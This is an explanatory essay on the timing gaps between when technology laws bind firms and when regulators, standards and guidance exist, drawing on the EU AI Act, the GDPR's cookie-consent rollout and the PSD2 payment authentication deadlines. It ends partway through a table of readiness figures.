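# When rules arrive before regulators and standards do in technology governance

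## What a law needs before firms can follow it and regulators can enforce it

Sequencing is the order and timing in which a technology law's duties, detailed rules, regulator, assessors and penalties come into being. Legislatures tend to write technical laws in outline. A statute may require a manufacturer to make a device safe, or a software company to make an AI system accurate, and leave other bodies to decide what counts as safe or accurate, how to test for it and who checks the result. Those bodies often finish late, but the duty still starts on the date set in the statute. The gap is the time between the day a duty binds firms and the day the missing rules, regulator, assessors or penalties are in place. In the past decade, gaps have opened in data protection, payments, medical devices, hiring software and artificial intelligence.

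### The dates of a law

Four dates matter to a firm. The legislature passes the law on the adoption date. The law becomes part of the legal order when it enters into force, though it may not yet oblige anyone to do anything. Firms must comply with its duties from the application date, and an authority may investigate and punish breaches from the enforcement date.

EU regulations usually enter into force twenty days after publication in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, but many apply only later. According to *FAQ n.19112* from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), legislators leave this interval so that authorities and firms can prepare their systems, procedures and documents. Until a regulation applies, nobody can enforce its duties or enjoy its rights. An aviation authority may still issue certificates early to avoid a last-day rush, as long as each one states that it takes effect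 only when the regulation applies.

A law's application date is often the day it becomes enforceable, and EASA treats it that way, but the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, separates the two. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its outright bans, on practices such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases, applied from 2 February 2025. The authorities responsible for enforcing those bans gained their powers on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so for six months the bans bound firms but no regulator could use the Act against them. For makers of general-purpose AI models (models able to do many tasks and to form part of many products), the gap was a year. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026,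 as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported. The Act's chapter on penalties applies from August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which sets the fines for those models, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

Legislators can also stagger dates to prevent a gap. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of October 2024 on the security of products with digital parts, applies in full from 11 December 2027. Its chapter on assessors applies from 11 June 2026, and its duty to report security problems applies three months later, according to the final provisions reproduced in *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)* by the compliance firm Prighter. Member states therefore have eighteen months to approve assessors before manufacturers need them.

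### The four parts that can be missing

A regulator supervises firms, takes complaints, answers questions and issues fines. Brazil's data protection law took effect before its regulator existed, so firms had no data protection regulator to fine them or answer their questions. Appointing an authority is not enough either. A year after the AI Act's bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them, and Ireland was still legislating to divide the work among its central bank, workplace relations body, media regulator and data protection commission.

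Technical standards translate legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Where a law requires accuracy, the standard gives engineers a test, a way to run it and a record to keep. European payment security rules came before such standards, and the EU later postponed its rules for high-risk AI because standards were missing.

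In EU product law the important kind of standard is the harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, the Commission asks one of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to write the standard, and a reference to it then appears in the Official Journal. From then on a firm that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The presumption does not extend to requirements the standard omits, and the German occupational safety body KAN warns in *Presumption of conformity* that even a listed standard may leave out necessary aspects.

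Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a firm can still comply with the law when none exists. It may use national or international standards, or its own specifications, but its technical documentation must then explain in more detail how the product meets the law, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment*. *How Standards Become Harmonised Under EU Law*, from the British standards body BSI, adds that authorities judge these alternatives without presuming that the product complies. Showing compliance this way is more expensive and less certain.

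The lack of a standard may hurt the public more than it hurts firms. A company that certifies its own system then has to decide for itself what "adequate" means, and Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that its paperwork in practice defines what the law requires, because courts have nothing else to compare it with. The article cites the Dutch tax administration, which used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. There was no published limit on error rates that might have forced a correction. Officials could still have ignored a limit, but people outside the agency would have had a number to hold them to. California and New York have deliberately let developers of the most capable AI models define adequacy in a similar way, by holding them to safety plans they write themselves.

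Guidance is a regulator's published reading of a legal duty, usually not binding. Implementing rules are binding details that a regulator or government adds after a statute passes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect before much of its guidance was settled, and New York City's law on hiring algorithms left employers to decide whether it covered them. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) that the Commission published almost 140 pages of guidance on the AI Act's bans two days after the bans began to apply. The firm expected courts and authorities to find the guidance persuasive, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

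Detailed guidance can also become outdated. Title VII, the American statute against employment discrimination, does not define an unfair hiring test. Federal agencies did that in 1978, with guidelines on how to compare pass rates between groups, what difference signals a problem and what kind of study shows that a test predicts performance. They had paper-and-pencil tests in mind. Just Security points out that employers who use machine learning to sort applicants have no equivalent guidelines, so for them the law in effect lacks that detail again.

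Manufacturers may assess many products themselves, but for others EU law requires a "notified body", an outside organisation that a member state has designated to check compliance. A shortage of notified bodies is harder to work around than a shortage of standards, because a firm can write its own specification but cannot issue the certificate it needs. EU medical device rules began with too few of these bodies. For AI, the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirm that only bodies designated under the Act may assess high-risk systems, and only the types of system that their designation covers. To cover the initial period, the amendment lets bodies already approved under certain product laws do this work for eighteen months, under conditions.

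### What a duty is worth during the gap

A duty that takes effect before regulators can enforce it is still law, and other people can act on it. The law firm Paul, Weiss told clients in February 2025 that anyone affected by a banned AI practice could already go to a national court, for instance for an injunction, although the AI Act gives no express right to damages. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025, takes a similar position on another early duty, which requires firms that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff understand it well enough. It says that a person who suffers harm may sue under national law, though the Act itself creates no right to compensation.

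Such suits are hard to win. Cabral (2025) suggests that the EU's new Product Liability Directive could help. If a claimant proves that a product is defective and that the damage is of a kind typical of the defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume the defect or the causal link. But skipping staff training does not by itself make a company's product defective, so the claimant must still link the missing training to a defect.

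Contracts probably matter more from day to day. Within four months of the literacy duty's start, the law firm Ropes & Gray reported in *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* (2025) that companies were passing training and competence requirements on to their suppliers. A supplier that ignores these contractual requirements breaches its contract, whether or not a regulator exists. Older laws also still apply. European data protection authorities had already acted against some of the practices the AI Act later banned.

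It is less clear whether a regulator can later punish a firm for what it did in the gap between a duty taking effect and enforcement beginning. When asked about this for the literacy duty, the Commission replied that "the prohibitions apply since 2 February 2025" and promised coherent application across the EU, which did not answer the question. The conduct was already unlawful, so a later fine would not punish something that was permitted at the time. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one applicable when the offence took place, and a firm facing a punitive fine for conduct that predates the penalty provisions would surely invoke that principle. This difficulty does not arise if the breach continues past the enforcement date. Past neglect can also count indirectly. An Irish regulator said publicly that a failure on literacy would more likely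 be an aggravating or mitigating factor in a wider case than lead to a case of its own.

The duty may also change before anyone enforces it. The literacy rule originally required firms to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The amended text, which Germany's network regulator quotes in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, requires them to take measures that support the development of that knowledge and adds that they need not guarantee any particular level. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and national authorities were due to begin supervising the duty in the first days of August. The stricter version was therefore binding for almost eighteen months without any authority supervising it.

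### Why legislators fix dates before the parts exist

Tying a law's start date to the completion of its supporting rules is legally possible, but it lets whoever writes those rules decide when the law begins, or whether it does. At least one EU regulation takes its application date from the entry into force of a later implementing regulation. Companies sit on the working groups that draft technical standards and, according to Just Security, have reasons to keep specifications loose. A floating date would also give them reasons to delay. With a fixed date, firms also suffer if the standards are late, and an understaffed authority has a deadline to show its finance ministry.

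In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council accepted that late standards, guidance and authorities had made the original date for high-risk AI unworkable. Fearing endless delay, they replaced it with new calendar dates and told the Commission to have the supporting material ready in good time "to avoid further delays".

Legislators also bargain over a law's start date. Some vote for a law because it starts soon, others because it starts late enough for their industries to adapt, and a vague requirement with a firm date can keep both groups' support when a detailed one would lose it. But vagueness can also provoke opposition. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022, left the definition of "high-impact" systems and most obligations to later regulations. Critics from industry, labour and civil society objected that they could not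 judge a law whose rules did not yet exist, and the bill died in 2025.

A deadline makes firms prepare only while they believe it will hold. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed duties under the EU AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives its entry into force as 27 July, six days before those duties would have applied. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called this the very last minute. By then, firms that had prepared on schedule had spent money that less diligent competitors had not.

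### Comply now or wait

A simple model shows what a firm weighs in the gap. The figures are invented. Suppose compliance costs an amount C whenever the firm does it. If the firm complies now, there is a chance q that later standards or guidance will force it to redo part of the work, at a cost R. If it waits until the detail has settled, it avoids the redo but runs a chance p of a penalty F for its conduct in the meantime. On average:

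- complying now costs C + q × R
- waiting costs C + p × F

Let C be 2 million, q one half, R 1 million and F 15 million. Complying now costs 2.5 million. Waiting costs 2.3 million if p, the chance of a penalty, is 2%, and 3.5 million if p is 10%. The two options cost the same when p is q × R / F, or about 3.3%.

C drops out of that last formula because the firm pays for compliance either way, so in this model the timing depends only on the expected cost of redoing the work and the expected penalty. Legislators and regulators can change both. A credible regulator raises p, and stable standards lower q. If q falls from one half to one tenth, a penalty risk of only 0.7% is enough to make early compliance cheaper. Bigger fines also help, but only in proportion to p. The AI Act's bans carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but in the six months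 before any authority could levy them, those fines gave firms little reason to comply unless they expected to be punished afterwards.

C matters again if the legislature might repeal the duty. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that it does so before the waiting firm has spent anything. Waiting then saves half a million on average, and the break-even risk doubles to about 6.7%. Postponing the duty saves less, because the firm still has to pay eventually.

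The model also leaves out damage to reputation, which can cost a firm a lot of money even without a fine, and customers who demand proof of compliance before they sign a contract. It treats all firms as alike. A large company may have a legal department that can follow a draft standard as it develops, which lowers its R, and a well-known name that makes it an obvious first target for regulators, which raises its p. A start-up with little money cannot lose more than it has, whatever the statutory maximum.

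The evidence on how much firms respond to AI laws that nobody yet enforces is suggestive at best. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and urged policymakers to use anticipated regulation as a signal to get companies to build up their capacity. They found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, while many practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations. But most of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review cannot separate the effect of a coming law from other pressures on those companies at the time.

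## The EU's data protection regulation took effect before its guidance was settled (2018)

We have better evidence of what firms did under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because anyone can check a website before and after a law applies. The GDPR sets the conditions under which organisations may collect, share and use information about people in the EU. It also covers foreign companies that target people there, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Brazil later modelled its law on it. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and it applied from 25 May 2018, which gave everyone two years to prepare.

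An EU regulation binds firms directly, without a national law to put it into effect. But governments still had to give their data protection authorities new powers, money and staff, and repeal the national laws based on the 1995 directive, which the GDPR replaced.

### What was not ready in May 2018

Eleven days before the GDPR took effect, only Austria, Germany, Slovakia and Sweden had taken the necessary national measures, according to Agence Europe's *Only four countries ready for imminent implementation of data protection regulation*. In August 2018 the law firm Baker McKenzie (2018) counted eighteen countries with a supplementary law and ten with only a bill. A year into the regulation, the EU's justice commissioner still named Greece, Slovenia and Portugal as laggards. Firms in those countries had to obey the GDPR anyway, but Meyer pointed out in *GDPR implementation bills* that it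 clashed in places with old national laws still in force.

The regulators were short of money as well as powers. In a Reuters survey that May, 17 of the 24 authorities that replied did not yet have the funding or the powers they needed (Busvine, Fioretti and Rosemain, 2018, *European regulators*). MediaPost's *A Slow Start* adds that only five had both fully in place, and that Italy's authority employed 122 people but thought it needed 300. The authorities had already jointly asked governments for resources during the transition. In a 2020 survey by their central board, 21 of 30 authorities still reported too few people, too little money or inadequate technology.

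Guidance came late and piecemeal. The authorities finished their joint guidelines on consent in April 2018, about six weeks before the GDPR took effect. Guidelines on which foreign companies it covers appeared in November, six months after it took effect. Firms waited longer for guidance on cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise the same person from one website to the next. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) lists the national guidelines in 23 countries. The earliest date from 2019, Germany's from 2022 and Belgium's from 2023, and ten countries had none.

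The GDPR also provides for certificates and approved codes of conduct, which firms can use to help show that they comply. The first certificate valid across the EU, Europrivacy, won approval only in October 2022.

The Commission proposed a new ePrivacy Regulation, with updated rules on cookies, to apply from the same day as the GDPR. The proposal stalled in the legislature, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. Websites therefore remained subject to the ePrivacy Directive, which since 2009 has required them to get consent before they store anything on a visitor's device that the service does not strictly need. The directive relies on EU data protection law for the meaning of consent, so websites had to apply the GDPR's higher standard of consent to the older cookie rules from the day the GDPR took effect.

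### What websites did at the deadline

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 sites in all, from January to October 2018. The researchers looked for privacy policies, compared successive versions of them and recorded which sites displayed cookie notices.

Half of the sites updated their privacy policies in the weeks before 25 May, while 15% had made no change since the GDPR's adoption in 2016. The share with a policy rose from 79.6% to 84.5%, and the share with a cookie notice from 46.1% to 62.1%. Over the following months, each share rose by only about one percentage point. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018, even though the GDPR requires concise information.

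Sites used an average of 3.5 outside tracking services in January, and the researchers found no significant change afterwards. Only 37 sites had begun to ask for explicit consent before tracking anyone. Scholars of regulation call this pattern symbolic compliance, in which firms adopt the visible forms a law requires, such as policies and notices, without changing the conduct it targets.

In a larger study, *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) did find a short-lived change in conduct. They scanned 27,303 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France and counted the outside technology vendors each site used, such as advertising networks and audience-measurement services. They ran the first scan in the two days before the deadline and thirteen more by early December 2018.

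One week after the GDPR applied, the average number of vendors per site had fallen about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline. By the end of the year the average had returned to its earlier level, although the number of advertising vendors, whom regulators had criticised most, remained 6% lower.

Small vendors lost the most. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, rose 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171. A monopoly scores 10,000, but these figures are low because they pool hundreds of vendors in different lines of business. Almost all of the increase came from Google and Facebook. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Website owners had no certificate by which to judge a small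 vendor's compliance, and a well-known name probably looked safer. Overall concentration had returned to its old level by December, but in advertising it was still 6% higher.

The rebound fits the model of waiting and complying set out earlier. In May, website owners could only guess at the chance of a penalty. By autumn, no authority had fined a site over its vendors, so owners could lower their estimates. But the study cannot prove that this is why vendors came back. It has only one scan from before the deadline and no clean control group, since foreign sites also changed their behaviour, and vendor use had already been growing by about 6% a year. The sudden fall is much easier to attribute to the GDPR than the slow recovery is.

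Some American publishers blocked European readers. On 25 May the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* showed EU readers a notice that the site was unavailable in most European countries. The *Washington Post* let visitors in only if they accepted tracking or bought a subscription. Blocking made commercial sense for a local American paper, which earned little from European readers but faced a maximum fine calculated on its worldwide revenue. Johnson and colleagues found a milder version of this response among sites with a small share of EU visitors, which cut more vendors than sites with a large share or none.

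The GDPR may not have applied to these publishers, since one of its recitals explains that a site is not covered merely because people in the EU can open it. But the law also covers companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, and a newspaper page full of advertising trackers might do that. The guidelines that addressed this question came out in November.

### Consent pop-ups that did not obtain valid consent

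Websites that kept their vendors needed visitors' consent, and most bought or borrowed a tool to collect it. The suppliers of these tools, known as consent management platforms, provide the pop-up, record the answer and pass it on.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested how well the tools worked in September 2019, sixteen months after the start. They searched the 10,000 most popular UK websites for the five leading tools and collected the pop-up designs of 680 sites. A design passed if it met three conditions:

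- the visitor had to do something explicit to consent, such as click a button;
- refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything;
- no optional box came already ticked.

Only 11.8% of the consent pop-ups passed the compliance test. About a third treated something other than a clear choice as consent, such as scrolling or merely visiting the page. Half had no button to refuse everything, and 56.2% had optional boxes ticked in advance. Among pop-ups that named the companies receiving data, the median number named was 315. The test did not cover wording, colour or button size, so 11.8% is close to the upper limit on compliance in this sample.

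To test the designs' effect, Nouwens and colleagues also gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into their ordinary browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small and mostly students, but the result agrees with a much larger German experiment they describe, in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were preselected.

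Four of the five tools appeared on at least one site that passed, so most of them could be set up properly. But their set-up menus let customers choose implied consent for EU visitors, which the law does not recognise.

### The advertising industry writes its own standard

A website could not obtain consent for hundreds of companies one by one. The GDPR requires a request for consent to name the companies that will process the data and their purposes, and those companies needed some way to learn what the visitor had answered. No regulator or standards body had provided a common format. IAB Europe, the trade association of the online advertising industry, published one in April 2018, a month before the deadline, and called it the Transparency and Consent Framework. It works as follows:

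1. A visitor opens a page, and the site's consent tool checks whether the browser already holds a choice from an earlier visit.
2. If it does not, the tool displays a pop-up with the purposes of the processing and the companies involved.
3. The tool encodes the visitor's answer as a line of letters and other characters, the "TC String", and places a cookie on the device.
4. The site sends the string to data brokers and advertising platforms. Many of them take part in real-time bidding, an automated auction that sells the advertising space while the page loads.
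5. Each recipient reads the string to see what the visitor accepted or refused, and is supposed to act on it.

The last step depends on trust because, as Degeling and colleagues observed about cookie tools in general, a visitor can opt out of another company's cookies only if that company cooperates. The string could also be wrong. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study by Matte, Bielova and Santos of 1,426 sites, 12.3% of which sent a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything.

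The framework spread because companies needed a common format by the time the regulation took effect. A consent string is useful only if the advertisers receiving it can read it, so each company that adopted the format made it more attractive to others. But no authority had checked the framework, and a site that followed it was not presumed to comply with the law, as it would have been with a harmonised standard. IAB Europe wanted to fix this by having it approved as an official code of conduct, according to the trade publication AdExchanger, but regulators received complaints about the framework first, in 2019.

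The Belgian data protection authority led the case because IAB Europe is based in Brussels, and under the GDPR one authority handles a cross-border case and consults the others concerned. On 2 February 2022, almost four years after the framework's launch, the Belgian authority fined IAB Europe 250,000 euros, with the agreement of the other authorities. Among other breaches, it found that the association had no valid legal basis for recording people's choices and that the pop-ups described the processing too vaguely for visitors to understand. IAB Europe had two months to submit a correction plan and, once the authority approved it, six months to carry it out.

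The dispute was then about whether someone who writes a standard is responsible for the data that other people process under it. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. IAB Europe argued that it only set rules for its members and never saw the data. It appealed to the Brussels Market Court, part of the city's court of appeal, which referred two questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

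On 7 March 2024, the CJEU ruled in *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024) that a string recording someone's preferences can be personal data, since companies can link it to identifiers such as an IP address. An association that sets binding rules for handling the string can be a joint controller with its members, even if it has no access to the data. But its responsibility does not automatically extend to members' later use of the data, such as for targeted advertising.

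The Market Court applied these answers on 14 May 2025. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), it annulled the Belgian decision because of procedural errors, but then decided the case itself, confirmed the breaches and imposed the same fine. It also held that IAB Europe was not a joint controller for the auctions themselves.

Both sides declared victory. Amnesty International's *Europe* (2025) called the ruling a major win for privacy and a message that the industry should abandon surveillance-based advertising. That overstates the ruling, which covered one association's duties under version 2.0 of the framework and did not forbid tracking-based advertising. IAB Europe (2025) selectively stressed the annulment and its own "limited role", although the court upheld the breaches and the fine. The judgment also did not directly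 settle the liability of the many websites and advertisers that used the framework.

The corrections were harder to secure than the fine. The Belgian authority approved IAB Europe's plan in January 2023, but the association challenged the approval and still did not have to carry out the plan when the court ruled in 2025. In January 2026 the Market Court annulled the approval too, according to IAB Europe (2026), because the plan went beyond the association's responsibility and the authority had not heard its side. The authority had to start again with a narrower order, more than seven and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. Meanwhile, *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), a technical study of cookie banners, notes that the framework was still widely adopted.

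IAB Europe's chief executive, Townsend Feehan, said in Digiday's *'It was surprising'* in 2022 that the authority should have issued guidance on the framework instead of pursuing a penalty, and that an early policy discussion would have saved a great deal of trouble. The criticism has some merit. Regulators left the industry to write its own rules and took years to say what was wrong with them, by which time thousands of sites had built on them. Still, IAB Europe launched the framework before anyone had approved it, and its members earned money from it while the case ran. The fine of 250,000 euros is small compared with that income. The case also gives other industry bodies a reason to avoid writing detailed standards, since doing so may make them legally responsible for personal data.

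### Were the rules clear enough without guidance?

Regulators argued that firms already knew what valid consent meant. The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and a recital rules out pre-ticked boxes. The authorities had told websites to obtain consent as early as 2012. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that pre-ticked boxes had also been invalid under the older law.

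The survey of UK pop-ups is a rough test of this argument. If late guidance had been the main obstacle, sites should have broken the rules mainly where the text was unclear. Yet more than half of them used pre-ticked boxes, which the text explicitly rules out. Missing guidance cannot explain that. A better explanation is that sites were unlikely to be punished and earned more when more users accepted.

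On other points the firms had a case. The GDPR does not specify where a button to refuse should go, and the authorities disagreed. The French authority, the CNIL, insisted that refusing must be as easy as accepting, with both options on the first screen. Dimova and colleagues quote Italian guidance under which the visitor's first action should always be to give consent, never to refuse it. A company with one website for both countries could not follow both. The CNIL also gave firms until March 2021 to adapt to its cookie rules, which suggests it did not think everything had been clear in 2018.

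Fines were slow to come, especially for cookies. The CNIL fined Google 50 million euros in January 2019 over how it sought consent when people set up Android phones. The first big fines for website cookies came only in December 2020, two and a half years after the regulation took effect, when the CNIL fined Google 100 million euros and Amazon 35 million. It used France's version of the ePrivacy Directive, an older law that the EU had meant to replace. This proved faster than using the new regulation because the CNIL did not have to leave the cases to the authorities in Ireland and Luxembourg, where the companies have their European headquarters. At the end of 2021, it fined Google another 150 million euros and Facebook 60 million for not giving users an easy way to refuse cookies.

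### The long run

Dimova and colleagues used web archives to replay old versions of 11,364 websites in 30 countries, at 25 points between 2018 and 2024. Among the 2,479 sites where they found a banner throughout, the share that let visitors both accept and refuse rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. Their software missed many banners, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Six years after the GDPR took effect, most of the banners it found still offered no way to refuse.

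The improvement came in two bursts, in 2022 and 2024. The timing in France suggests that fines caused the first. The researchers saw no comparable jump after the CNIL published its recommendation in 2020, or when its grace period ended in March 2021. After the fines at the end of 2021, they counted 16% more French sites with a button to refuse by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. Private complaints also worked. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints about 500 sites using one popular consent tool, and 42% of them had fixed the problems by August.

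Across countries, however, compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). This is weak evidence that regulators would do better to write guidelines than to pursue offenders, because the calculation records only whether a country ever published guidelines, not when. Austria counts as a country with guidance although its guidelines date from 2023, near the end of the period, and its sites had done better than average all along. An active authority probably leads to both guidelines and better banners. The French sequence is stronger evidence, though it covers one country and one of the study's authors works for the CNIL.

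Compliance rose at about the same pace on sites with and without an outside consent tool, which suggests that website owners made the changes themselves, rather than the tools' suppliers. Regulators usually pursue the owners one at a time, although three suppliers accounted for about 62% of the market in 2024. Nouwens and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that authorities concentrate on the suppliers.

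Better banners have probably not changed the advertising business. The European Commission's study *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026) concluded that much of the market's innovation had grown "misaligned with the objectives of EU law", including privacy. Dimova and colleagues want the EU to move the choice out of banners. They support Article 88b of the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which would let people set their preferences once, for example in the browser, and require websites to respect them.

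## European payment security rules ran ahead of their technical standards (2018 to 2022)

A new security check for online card payments works only if all the organisations that handle the payment, at least four, support it, whereas a website owner can fix a consent pop-up alone. The EU ran into this problem with its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which applied from 13 January 2018, four months before the GDPR. Payment regulators responded by announcing that they would delay enforcing a binding rule until a specified date.

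PSD2 required banks and other payment firms to apply strong customer authentication (SCA), which means asking for two independent proofs of identity before an electronic payment. It also required banks to give authorised outside firms safe access to customers' accounts. The directive left the details to technical standards. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national banking supervisors, drafted these standards, and the Commission adopted them.

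Legislators expected the drafting to take time, so they set the two duties to begin eighteen months after the standards entered into force. According to the EBA (2019), work on the standards began in 2015, the Commission adopted them in November 2017, and the Official Journal published them in March 2018. They applied from 14 September 2019, twenty months after the rest of the directive. Firms had the detailed text for a year and a half before it bound them, but it did not contain everything they needed.

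### What has to change for one card payment

PSD2 recognises three kinds of proof: something only the customer knows, such as a password; something only the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. The check requires two proofs of different kinds, and stealing one must not give a thief the other. For an online payment, the check must also produce a code that works only for that amount and payee, so that a criminal cannot reuse it.

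When someone enters a card number to buy something online, the shop's payment software, often from an outside supplier called a gateway, starts an identity check. It sends a request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The bank's server determines whether to require proof and, if so, opens a page or phone app where the buyer confirms the purchase. The result returns to the shop, whose own payment firm (the "acquirer") then asks the bank for the money. If the shop skips the check, the bank can refuse the payment and ask the shop to try again with the check included.

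These messages follow a common protocol, 3-D Secure, which the card networks had to update. Banks had to install servers that could read the new messages and enrol every customer in a method that met the law. Gateways had to rebuild their software, and acquirers had to move their shops onto it. If a bank refused all unchecked payments too early, its own customers could not use their cards in many shops. A shop that installed the software early gained nothing if the buyer's bank could not respond. The *EBF Statement* (2019), from the European Banking Federation, the banks' lobby group, argued that the rules could work only once the whole chain was ready, including retailers.

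PSD2 required banks and acquirers to comply but placed no direct duty on card networks, gateways or shops. The EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on its technical advice* (2022), a review for the Commission, concluded that the card networks had delivered their protocols late and that this had left banks and acquirers unready. So the official standards came out in time, but the private standard that firms needed to implement them did not, and the companies writing it had no legal deadline.

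Firms were also unsure which methods qualified. The EBA had named no technologies in the standards, to keep the standards from becoming outdated. It published a list of acceptable and unacceptable methods only on 21 June 2019, twelve weeks before the duty began. Under that list, the number printed on a card counts as neither knowledge nor possession, so the common combination of card details and a texted code supplied only one of the two required proofs.

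### Access to bank accounts

The second duty concerned firms that read a customer's account data, for example to show balances from several banks in one app, or that start payments directly from the account. Before PSD2, these firms relied on screen scraping. The customer gave the firm an online banking username and password, and the firm's software logged in as the customer, then copied figures off the page or filled in a payment form. The bank could not tell the software from its customer, and the firm could see everything the customer could see. Firms kept using this method because it worked with almost any bank without the bank's cooperation.

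Strong authentication threatened to abruptly cut off outside firms that logged in with customers' stored passwords, because banks would also require proof from the customer's phone. Banks therefore had to provide another way in. They could build a dedicated interface through which outside firms' programs could request data, or adapt the customer's login page so that those firms could identify themselves there. Banks also had to open a test facility by March 2019, six months before the standards took effect, so that outside firms could try their connections.

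Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) evidently doubted that the new connections would be ready. According to Wired-Gov's *SCA*, a notice from September 2019, the FCA kept that month's deadline for opening accounts to outside firms but gave banks, in certain circumstances, until 14 March 2020 to add strong authentication to online banking. It wanted to avoid disrupting customers and the outside firms.

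Even afterwards, a bank with a dedicated interface normally had to keep a fall-back in case the interface failed, usually the old route through the customer's login page. Each bank could also design its interface differently, so an outside firm had to build and maintain many connections. By May 2022 about 400 non-bank firms were authorised to offer these services. In its 2022 review, the EBA asked the Commission to require a dedicated interface from every bank, drop the fall-back requirement and explore a common standard written by the industry. A common standard would have been more useful before banks built their separate interfaces.

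### Forbearance with a migration plan

In June 2019 the EBA said that it could not legally postpone a date fixed in EU law, and that firms had had enough time because the directive had defined strong authentication in 2015. But it accepted that shops in particular might not be ready, so it allowed national regulators, exceptionally, to give payment firms "limited additional time". A firm qualified only if it drew up a migration plan, agreed it with its regulator and carried it out quickly.

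At first, some national regulators offered no flexibility while others announced their own migration periods, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *New deadline for strong customer authentication*. An international shop might have customers under several of these regimes. On 16 October 2019, a month after the duty began, the EBA set a single deadline of 31 December 2020 for online card payments and asked national regulators to collect progress figures from firms in the meantime.

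Among law firms, Bird & Bird's *Strong Customer Authentication (SCA)* called the June opinion a de facto postponement, and Simmons & Simmons' *Strong Customer Authentication* (2019) called the October one an EU-wide period of regulatory forbearance, meaning a regulator's announced decision not to enforce a binding duty for a time. The EBA relied on an article of its founding regulation that tells it to build a common supervisory culture and consistent practices. That article supports coordinating national regulators, but it is a weak basis for suspending a rule that the legislature had made binding. National regulators can choose which breaches to pursue, but promising not to pursue a whole class of them for fifteen months goes well beyond choosing cases. The EBA itself now seems to treat the period as a postponement, since its press release (EBA, 2025) dated the legal requirement to 2020,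 although it had applied since September 2019.

The weak basis for forbearance mattered less to customers than it might have, because forbearance did not change the directive's rules on who pays for fraud. If a bank did not ask for strong authentication, its customer bore no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer had acted fraudulently. A shop or acquirer that could not accept strong authentication had to compensate the bank. These rules gave firms some financial reason to prepare even while regulators held back from enforcement.

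The UK also delayed enforcement, and for longer. The FCA first gave firms until 14 March 2021, then added six months because of the pandemic. Its notice, *Strong customer authentication and coronavirus*, protected firms from enforcement only if they followed a phased plan coordinated by UK Finance, the banking trade association. The FCA's *Deadline extension for Strong Customer Authentication* then moved the deadline to 14 March 2022, thirty months after the duty had begun, to limit disruption to consumers and merchants.

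### Did the milestones work?

The progress figures make it possible to check. The EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) includes these medians across member states for online card payments:

| | June 2020 | Sept 2020 | Dec 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops able to support the check | 70% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
| Cards set up for it | 62% | 64% | 91% | 98% |
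| Customers enrolled | 61% | 53% | 76% | 89% |
| Non-compliant payments, reported by card issuers | 73% | 63% | 60% | 11% |
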